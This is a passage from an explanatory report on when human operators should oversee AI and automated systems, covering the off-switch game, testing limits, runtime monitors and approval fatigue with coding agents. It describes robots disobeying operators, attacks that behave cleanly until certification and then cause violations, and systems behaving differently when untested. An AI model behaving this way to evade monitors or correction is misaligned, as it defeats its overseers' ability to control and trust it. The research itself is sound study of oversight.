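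The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person might care about. When Milli and colleagues removed some of these features from the model in simulations, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features did little harm and made the robot more obedient. For example, a car's model of its owner might cover speed and comfort but not snow on the road. If the owner tries to take over because the car is going too fast for the snow, the car may treat this as a mistake.

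When designers fail to foresee a situation, their model often lacks a feature that matters in it. The theorem in favour of autonomy assumes that no such features are missing, so it excludes the problem that worries critics of design-time control. Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its own estimate would have led to the same action. A robot with the right features should nearly always agree at this early stage, so frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing and that the robot should keep obeying. This test can detect only gaps that show up in those ten orders.

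The same difficulty affects the off-switch game, because a robot with the wrong kind of uncertainty may not defer when it should. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey argues that a system should accept human redirection even if its first version contains errors. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the goal as a shutdown command that depends on one small verified module rather than on a correct model of human wishes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks the system's goals strictly, placing deference to people above the task. Both approaches use design-time control to protect operator control.

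### A worked threshold

A small example shows how good an operator must be. An action gains 10 if the situation is one the machine was built for and loses 50 if it is not, which happens with probability p. Acting alone, the machine earns on average

10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p.

Now add an operator who can veto the action, for a result of zero. The operator errs with probability e in either direction, by vetoing a sound action or allowing a bad one. The average becomes

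10(1 − p)(1 − e) − 50pe.

The operator improves on the machine alone when the expected losses prevented exceed the expected gains lost to mistaken vetoes, or 50p(1 − e) > 10(1 − p)e. At p = 0.1, e must be below 5/14, or about 0.36. If the operator errs one time in five, p must be above 2/42, or about 4.8%. When better design lowers p below that level, this operator's vetoes lose more than they save on average.

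| Chance of an unsuitable situation (p) | Machine alone | With an operator who errs 20% of the time | With a flawless operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| 4% | 7.6 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| 30% | −8.0 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

At p = 4%, removing the fallible operator is the right decision, but the machine still earns 2 less per action than it would with a flawless operator. Good design works better than a weak operator here but doesn't fully make up for the lack of a good one. The gap is always 50p, so only a lower p can reduce it.

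When failures are rare, most of the loss from an operator's errors comes from mistaken vetoes. At p = 1%, an operator who caught every bad case would save 0.5 per action on average, but vetoing about 5% of the sound actions would cancel that gain. The example also uses a single error rate, whereas the fallible person in the off-switch game makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. It undervalues real operators if they notice large dangers easily, and overvalues them if rare dangers catch them off guard. A later section covers experiments that measured e in operators.

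When designers reduce p, e may rise. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can accept a machine's answer or work out their own. Working it out takes effort, so it can be rational to accept the machine's answer even when the person would be more accurate. As the machine improves, checking its answers becomes less worthwhile.

### The cost of delay

If consulting the operator reduces the payoff by 1 each time, because it delays the action or takes the operator away from other work, consulting is worthwhile in fewer cases. At p = 0.1, e must now be below 4/14, or about 0.29. An operator who errs one time in five helps only if p exceeds 3/42, or about 7.1%, and even a flawless operator helps only if p exceeds 2%. If each consultation reduces the payoff by 5, no operator is worth consulting at p = 0.1. With an airbag, waiting for approval would eliminate the entire benefit, so the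 operator's accuracy is irrelevant.

Waiting for a person's approval can be less worthwhile for a machine when other machines are involved. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond study whether machines that would each defer to a person still do so when they interact. If each machine predicts that a rival may act without approval, waiting may mean losing an advantage.

A rule that minimises total cost may allow more incidents. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates a project that switches between human and AI control. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 reduced the time people spent in charge and increased the average number of incidents from about 5.1 to 6.2 when the AI started in control. An employer might reasonably prefer this arrangement, but the people affected by the incidents might not.

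### Asking only in doubtful cases

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the off-switch results, describes a household robot that asks permission before rinsing each plate. Such a robot would be practically useless, even though it would never do anything unwanted. Designers can avoid much of this problem by having the machine ask only when it has reason to.

In the earlier case where p is 4%, an operator who errs one time in five does more harm than good by checking every action. If a runtime monitor flags one action in ten as doubtful, and these include three quarters of the bad ones, then 30% of flagged actions are bad, compared with only about 1.1% of the rest. Having the machine stop whenever the monitor flags an action raises the average from 7.6 to 8.4. Having the operator decide the flagged cases instead raises it to about 8.7. The same operator therefore helps a little when checking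 only flagged actions, although most of the improvement comes from the monitor.

The operator must also understand what a request for help means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a collapsed bracket, which the floor operator cannot see. A safe retrieval is worth 430 on average and a hazardous one −840. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the expected value of a retrieval is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and the operator would allow it even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead, most likely toppling the stack.

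If both sides understand that the robot sends a request only when it has detected a hazard, the operator learns of the hazard from the request and stops the robot. Tong therefore recommends making requests credible, for example by keeping them scarce. Without this understanding, operators can still learn to distrust the robot by seeing it topple stacks. Even the best protocol depends on the robot detecting that something is wrong. For example, an anti-tank weapon that had confidently mistaken a bulldozer for a tank would not send a request.

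### What the numbers leave out

Designers may not know p, but in this example knowing its average is enough to decide whether an operator helps, because the payoff changes in proportion to p. If designers think that p is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, the average is 8% and the operator who errs one time in five is worth having, even though it would be better to remove them if p were known to be 1%. A period of supervised operation may also reveal which figure is right. The next section discusses how far testing can put an upper bound on p beforehand.

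The example also treats each action separately, although many copies of one program may fail together. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and p is 4%. If they fail independently, about 40 fail and the loss is around 2,000. If they share a flaw that affects all of them or none, there is a 4% chance that they all fail at once and the loss is 50,000. The average loss is the same, but a thousand stopped taxis can block ambulances where forty scattered ones would not. A shared failure can also overwhelm the operators, as the San Francisco blackout did, so that e rises at the same time as p. But one person who recognises the problem can halt the whole fleet with a single order.

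A person may also make the same errors as the machine if both rely on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that advice from a weak AI makes a person's decisions worse than they would be without it when the two have heavily overlapping information and the person treats it as independent.

The calculation leaves out accountability. An operator who barely changes the average result might still be able to answer for a death, if they had enough time and information to make a real decision. The calculation also assumes that everyone accepts weighing a benefit of 10 against a harm of 50. Someone who believes that the law requires a person able to cancel an attack, or that a machine's decision to kill offends human dignity, will not change their mind because p has fallen below 4.8%.

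### Deciding which rules to apply at run time

Real systems have many rules, and designers rarely have values for p and e for each one. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, offer a simpler test for software agents that carry out tasks with several steps. A rule is a candidate for enforcement at run time if it meets three conditions:

- **Observable:** someone or something can detect the relevant event before or at the moment of action.
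- **Decidable:** the rule is clear enough for a program to apply without unacceptable ambiguity.
- **Timely:** intervention can come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task.

If a rule fails one of these conditions but records can later show whether the system followed it, Koch and Wellbrock assign it to auditing. If the relevant facts are unavailable both during and after the event, they assign the rule to design time. They leave rules that depend on contested values or context to human judgment. In their example of an agent that buys supplies for a company, a program can check that each supplier is on an approved list and hold large orders for a person's approval. People review whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly.

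The example also shows how a well-placed rule can fail. An outdated record may let an order go to an unapproved supplier, and a blanket ban on unlisted suppliers may block a legitimate emergency purchase. Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that applying the test takes judgment, and nobody has shown whether different people would sort the same rules the same way. The yes-or-no answers also do not show the trade-offs in the worked example, where a small change in delay or accuracy can reverse the decision.

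The test is still useful beyond office software. The table applies it to rules from the earlier sections.

| Rule | Result | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire the airbag at a small child | A seat sensor can apply it in time, but a person cannot | Automatic monitor |
| Keep the weapon inside a marked area | Observable, decidable and timely | Automatic monitor |
| Do not strike bulldozers | Not observable if the sensors confuse them with tanks | Limits on place and time, set before launch |
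| Do not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage | Not decidable by a simple rule | A person with current information |

The last rule causes the most trouble for an off-the-loop weapon, because nobody can apply human judgment after launch and an audit comes too late to help the people the weapon hit. That leaves only strict limits, set in advance, on what the weapon can target and where, like those the ICRC recommends.

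## What testing and proof can establish before deployment

In the worked example, an operator who errs one time in five is worth having only if unsuitable situations make up more than about 4.8% of cases. Before designers remove that operator, they need evidence that the rate is lower than that. They can run the machine many times and count its failures, or try to prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen.

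### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent of one another and representative of real use. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence 1 − a that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough clean trials that a machine with failure rate p would have at most a chance a of passing them all:

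(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/a) / −ln(1 − p). For small p the denominator is almost exactly p, so

n ≈ ln(1/a) / p.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/a) is about 3, so supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 4.8% takes about 3/0.048, or roughly 60, trials without a failure. Many machines can complete these in a few days.

The best-known requirement in civil aviation is much stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At 99% confidence, ln(1/a) is about 4.6, so testers would need 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or more than 500,000 years. The requirement is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each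 aircraft also carries many such systems.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to driverless cars. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Robotaxi companies now run fleets of thousands, and a later section covers what their mileage shows.

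Other methods can need far more trials than this. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to publish an acceptable failure probability and developers to certify neural networks against it by sampling. Their method adds random glare, scratches or sensor noise to a test image, fits a bell curve to the network's confidence in its best wrong answer, and uses the curve to estimate the chance of a mistake. It then averages over many images and bounds the error of the average with Hoeffding's inequality. For n results between 0 and 1, this inequality limits the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more to exp(−2nt²). Even if the measured failure rate is zero, certifying a rate of δ requires t = δ, and so

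n ≥ ln(1/a) / (2δ²).

Levy and Perl take one in a billion at 99% confidence as their example and note that developers can calculate n in advance, but they don't give the figure. It is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, 500 million times as many as the zero-failure bound requires. A computer checking a billion images per second would need 73 years. The inequality requires so many samples because it also covers results that vary widely, whereas the results of a machine that almost never fails hardly vary. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is notoriously conservative.

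| Claim | Confidence | Clean trials, zero-failure bound | Samples, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.8% per trial | 95% | 61 | 650 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 per demand | 99% | 46,000 | 230 million |
| Below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 95% | 275 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Below 1 in a billion per hour | 99% | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Testers can use a bell curve to estimate the rate of rare failures without waiting for them to happen, but the estimate is hard to check when the rate is as low as one in a billion. In one check, on a language model reading text with typing errors, the method estimated robustness at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That gap of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

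### Attempts to get round the numbers

Butler and Finelli looked for shortcuts in reliability testing at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

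One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from the failure rates seen during debugging, since each repair should make a program more reliable. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. A curve fitted to these figures predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain are harder to find and less worth fixing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

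Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version failed once in a million runs, and they failed independently, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers get the same ones wrong. Testers also can't easily establish that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe versions that fail together once in ten million hours, which is a thousand times more often than if they were independent, but still so rarely that a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure.

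Systems that act rarely, such as airbags and reactor shutdown systems, are the exception because they need less testing time. If a system makes one decision a month and testers can check a decision in a tenth of a second, testing to the same one-in-a-billion target takes 16 days by Butler and Finelli's formula. British nuclear guidelines assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, and required separate protection to make up the difference. Testers can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with about 46,000 failure-free trials.

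For aircraft software, regulators instead certified the way developers had built and checked it. According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority conceded that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Levy and Perl, relying on a 2011 paper, report that no failure of software certified under the main aviation standard had caused a commercial aircraft crash. That record shows that very reliable software is possible, but it comes from aircraft with pilots on board, and nobody could have demonstrated the software's reliability beforehand.

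Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their 1993 argument and agreed that much faster computers now let testers simulate far more hours of operation. They thought this moved the doubt to whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone could show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

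### What earlier evidence and fleet data add

Developers usually know something about a machine before its first road test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked out how much that knowledge is worth. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that a car already meets its design goal of ε deaths per mile, and wants to be 95% sure that it does no worse than the human rate p. The assessor assumes nothing else about the likely death rate, and the calculation takes the least favourable possibility. For a test without deaths, the number of miles comes to

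n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

The calculation uses 19 because 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. If the goal is for the vehicle to be 100 times safer than human drivers, an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 69 million miles of road testing instead of RAND's 275 million. One who starts at 10% needs 476 million. One who starts at 95% needs none, so in this calculation a strong enough prior belief replaces the test.

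Much therefore depends on whether the prior belief is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, or on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional methods. Another possible basis is a company's record. If a development method has worked in all of its n previous projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten projects. This estimate requires that each earlier product reached the required reliability, and nobody may have shown that for any of them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that below a certain level of initial confidence, testing is futile because even favourable results eventually make the assessor less confident.

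Fleets accumulate miles quickly, but only after release. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting dilemma, in which developers can resolve their uncertainty only by deploying at scale, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy. Developers can partly avoid this by releasing a few vehicles, limiting the harm they can do, and adding more as the record grows. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a version of this approach, called "confidence bootstrapping", in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Human supervisors can limit the harm in the early stages, so operator control may help produce the evidence needed to operate without it later.

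That evidence is harder to interpret than a plain mileage figure. When a monitor brakes or a human takes the wheel and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that the intervention was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what the car would have done otherwise. A log can also be too coarse, counting a monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors may then reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the log cautiously.

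The mileage formulas also assume that the chance of a failure per mile stays constant, but a software update can change it. An update may fix one fault and introduce a worse one. A strict tester would restart the count after each update, which is impractical for a company that updates its fleet often. Researchers have developed methods for carrying over part of the old evidence, but these require independent grounds for thinking the new version is at least as good.

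### When use does not resemble the tests

All these calculations assume that the trials represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability can be defined only for a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. For example, first-generation airbags' good record with adults was no evidence that they were safe for infants.

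Suppose the anti-tank weapon from the earlier sections passes 60 trials on open ground without an error. That supports an error rate below 4.8% on open ground. If one mission in ten takes place near farmland, and the weapon mistakes a bulldozer for a tank in 60% of those missions, its overall error rate is at least 6%. More trials on open ground would tighten the estimate for open ground but would not change the 6%.

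Levy and Perl accept this limit for their own certificate. It covers only the range of images and disturbances that the regulator has defined, and it lapses if conditions fall outside that range. Even within the range, random sampling can miss a small region where the network fails badly. They propose a runtime monitor to detect unfamiliar conditions, such as extreme weather, but it would probably miss a bulldozer that its sensors register as a tank.

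Narrowing the operating domain helps more reliably. If a commander may release the weapon only over open desert, desert trials are representative and the statistical bound they give applies. This is the statistical case for strict limits on where the weapon is deployed. The testing burden grows quickly in cities because testers cannot list the conditions they would need to sample.

### An adversary who waits for the certificate

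A more serious failure occurs when someone adapts their behaviour to the certificate. For example, software made some cars run cleanly during official emissions tests but not on the road. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm such behaviour can cause.

Let S₀ be the trial at which an untouched system would earn its certificate, n the total number of trials in testing and later use, and v the chance of a violation on each trial when an attacker interferes. An attacker who does nothing until the system passes, and interferes every time afterwards, causes on average

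v · E[(n − S₀)₊]

violations, where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The proof is short. Until the certificate arrives, the evaluator sees exactly what an untouched system would have shown, and therefore issues the certificate at the same moment. After that the evaluator no longer acts on what happens, and each remaining trial produces a violation with probability v.

More demanding tests do not help. Suppose an evaluator passes untouched systems with probability at least 1 − γ and then allows H uses without inspection. The attacker can cause at least H(v − p)(1 − γ) more violations than an untouched system would, where p is the untouched system's rate. With 1,000 uses, v = 0.5, p = 0 and a pass rate of 95%, that is at least 475 extra violations, whether the evaluator required 60 clean trials or 60 billion. The zero-failure bound still holds for the behaviour that the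 evaluator tested, but the system stops behaving that way after the test.

The result guarantees harm only if four conditions hold. The attacker must be able to leave everything the evaluator observes unchanged during testing, know when the system passes, and still have access afterwards. The certificate must also be final, so that later violations cannot revoke it.

Singh tested the idea in simulations. In one, an attacker suppressed collision warnings among cooperating robots, but only after certification. The robots' planned paths then came too close together in 34 of 36 runs. The certificate was deliberately weak, requiring only three clean runs here, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how a serious certification programme would fare. In a simulated bank, AI agents violated security goals in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of 191 without it. Singh estimates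 that the attack added 1.98 violations for every four tasks.

Keeping the certificate secret gave limited protection. Singh let a language model control the attack and gave it only unreliable hints about whether testing was still under way. The model's average estimate of the chance that testing had ended was 7% during testing and 74% afterwards.

An enemy in war comes close to meeting the conditions. The enemy can leave a weapon alone while its makers test it, then observe it in use and keep controlling much of what its sensors detect, for example by placing decoys. An attacker may not be necessary if a system has learned to behave differently when nobody is testing it, which a later section discusses.

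Continued monitoring changes the outcome because it allows the certificate to be revoked. Singh built a monitor that tracked violations and permanently stopped the system when they became too frequent. Against an attacker who knew the monitor's exact rule and could see its current reading, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, partly because the agents did less work, completing only about half of their tasks. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

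Such a monitor needs no human operator, so designers can build it in advance, but it does need trustworthy reports of violations and a safe way to stop. It also relies on violations that have already happened, which is tolerable for a bank that can reverse a payment but much less so for a weapon.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

A proof can cover every case within its scope, including cases nobody thought to test. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural networks take a few numbers for the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and output advice, such as turning left or carrying on. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that within stated ranges of distance and speed, the networks they checked never give the all-clear when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

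Each of the 300 neurons in such a network either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once a solver fixes which of the two each neuron does, the network reduces to linear arithmetic that the solver can check exactly. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the solver must rule out vast numbers of them without checking each one. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the network's size. According to Levy and Perl, exact methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons and require access to the network's weights, which companies rarely share.

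Even a complete proof covers only what the network does with the numbers it receives. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, or the other aircraft turns in a way the designers did not expect, the network may behave exactly as proved and the aircraft may still collide. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out more generally in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that the real product and environment may differ from that description. Bridge engineers allow for such differences by making the structure stronger than their model requires. Software has no obvious equivalent, because a small change in its input can produce a completely different result.

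For the anti-tank weapon, engineers can express the rule "do not fire outside the marked area" in coordinates and prove that the software obeys it, provided that its position readings are correct. To prove that the weapon never fires at a bulldozer, they would first need a formal definition of every way a bulldozer can appear to the sensors, and writing one would probably require solving the recognition problem.

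Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want to extend proof to much more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the model. The model can be inexact, allowing for a wide range of possible events, and the verifier can establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

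Critics doubt that anyone can adequately model a city street or a human body, or write a specification that captures everything people mean by harm. A very cautious model might avoid false guarantees, but it might also forbid nearly every useful action. Both sides accept that a proof is only as reliable as its model, so they mostly disagree about how many important tasks can be modeled well enough. The size of the networks is a separate obstacle, and in April 2026 Levy and Perl still gave it as one of their reasons for choosing sampling over proof.

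Designers can avoid part of that obstacle by leaving the large network unproved and placing a small, simple checker between it and the outside world. The proof then has to cover only the checker. Zhao and colleagues would use a safety subsystem of this kind to justify prior confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommended isolating safety functions in separate, simple parts. In 1993 they thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of none that yet qualified. By 2011 the tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

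## Experiments on how well human operators intervene

The operator in the earlier worked example erred one time in five. Researchers have measured how often real drivers, doctors and software users make such errors, and the results vary greatly with the task. Someone deciding whether to remove an operator should compare the machine alone with the machine and the operator it would really have, who may be bored, rushed or responsible for several systems. Most of the experiments involve operators like these, and few give the operator enough time, information and authority together.

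### Vigilance and automation bias

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does by itself, the less its operator practises the task and follows what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the evidence found that people watch a usually reliable machine less closely and tend to accept its advice even when it is wrong, a tendency called *automation bias*. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, count both tendencies among the most consistently documented findings in research on automation.

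*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed radiologists mammograms along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. The experiment shows that a doctor who sees the AI's answer first is a poor independent check on it. It did not measure how often a real AI makes wrong suggestions, so a hospital cannot use it to decide whether to let the AI work alone.

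A better AI can lead operators to rely on it too much. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, recruiters given a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. This fits the decision model in which checking becomes less worthwhile as the machine improves. People also make the opposite mistake and discount an AI that is right.

### Taking back control of a car

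Some automated cars drive themselves until they encounter a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines *takeover time* as the interval between this signal and the driver's first conscious input. The car's designers largely determine whether the driver takes over soon enough, because they decide how early the car gives the signal.

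*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports that drivers take about 2.72 seconds on average to resume control after the car requests it, and usually have 3 to 7 seconds between the request and a collision. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds. Many drivers will need longer than this average, though the paper treats it as the minimum a driver needs. In its road tests, two cars drifted out of their lane after reaching the limits of their automation. The request came 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. A driver who waited for the request had almost no chance of preventing this, though an attentive driver might have noticed the drift without it.

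A driver can grab the wheel without understanding the situation, so a quick takeover is not necessarily safe. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of their surroundings looked back at the road sooner, but awareness added little to explaining how soon they consciously took control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time depends strongly on conditions and that much of the research uses simulators. Researchers can control the traffic and the timing of the takeover request in a simulator, but drivers on real roads often take over without a request, so there is no starting point for measuring takeover time.

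### Whether people and AI do better together

An operator who reviews a machine's decisions forms a team with it, and researchers have compared many such teams with the person and the machine each working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. In 2026 they published an automated update, *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find and analyse new experiments involving generative AI. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of them include the AI working alone.

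| Comparison | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Generative AI, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The average in the 2024 analysis combines gains and losses. Teams outperformed both members when the person was better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the team. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

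The evidence for this loss varies by period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. It also cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, who gave teams examples unlike the AI's training data on three difficult tasks. The teams still did no better than the AI alone, even though human judgment might be expected to help most with such examples.

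In more than 95% of the human–AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an operator with a veto does. So when the machine is more accurate than the person, having a person review every decision will probably lower average performance. But accuracy scores usually count all errors equally, so they can fail to reflect the value of an operator who prevents one very harmful error.

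### Approving what software agents do

Software agents are a clear case of the problem of rare errors. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs on the user's computer. It originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warned of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

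Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

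The human reviewers and the automated check also missed many of the same bad commands. The check missed 116, and people caught only 6 of those. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of bad commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. In terms of the override threshold, the human reviewers do little harm because they rarely veto a sound action, but they also add little because they miss so many bad ones.

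Some features of the test may have made people look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them. The published comparison also leaves out harmless commands that the automated check blocked. Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to the check.

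People do better when bad actions are common and easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of this overreach. Some of the overreach they allowed may not have been an error, since a participant might have wanted the lounge pass.

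Yan also tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance, a kind of deployment setting. Thirty-five participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went through ran automatically. This is weak evidence against firm limits, because participants seldom set any and because Yan recruited some of this group later instead of assigning everyone at random.

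Frequent requests can also lead people to stop supervising. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes users of OpenAI's coding agent who switched to a mode without checks, or wrote rules so broad that they allowed every command beginning with the word "python". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had let the agent act without asking and 31 in which the request did not make the consequences clear. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the reviewer's attention as limited. In this model, an agent that asks 500 times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times. The paper did not test this on people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers fits it.

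### Why supervision may still be necessary

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that supervision of agents is failing but still consider it necessary. They argue that testing before release is not enough. Agents choose their own steps in many different settings, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance, and most organisations can't afford to test long sequences thoroughly. Reviewing only the finished work misses errors, and some actions are irreversible, so they conclude that people must judge what the agent does while it is running.

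The point about testing is convincing, but it only shows that something, not necessarily a person, must judge actions at run time. Anthropic's automated check does this without a complete list of possible actions. Designers can also limit what needs judging, for example by giving an agent no access to customer records. A person can still supply information the checker lacks, such as what a vague instruction was meant to cover. Anthropic's system returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

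Mitchell and colleagues argue that better-aligned AI will still need supervision. Developers often train models on human approval, and a tired supervisor may approve whatever sounds confident. Training on those approvals could produce agents whose plans are easy to skim and hard to question. Nobody has yet demonstrated this predicted feedback loop in a deployed agent, but it is a reason not to treat approval as proof of quality.

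The experiments also don't show that an agent is safer without supervision. Anthropic compared human reviewers with an automated reviewer, and stopping 13.6% of dangerous commands is better than stopping none. Weak supervision can still do harm if it gives designers false confidence, for instance if they grant an agent broader access because a person will approve each step.

### Improving the operator's job

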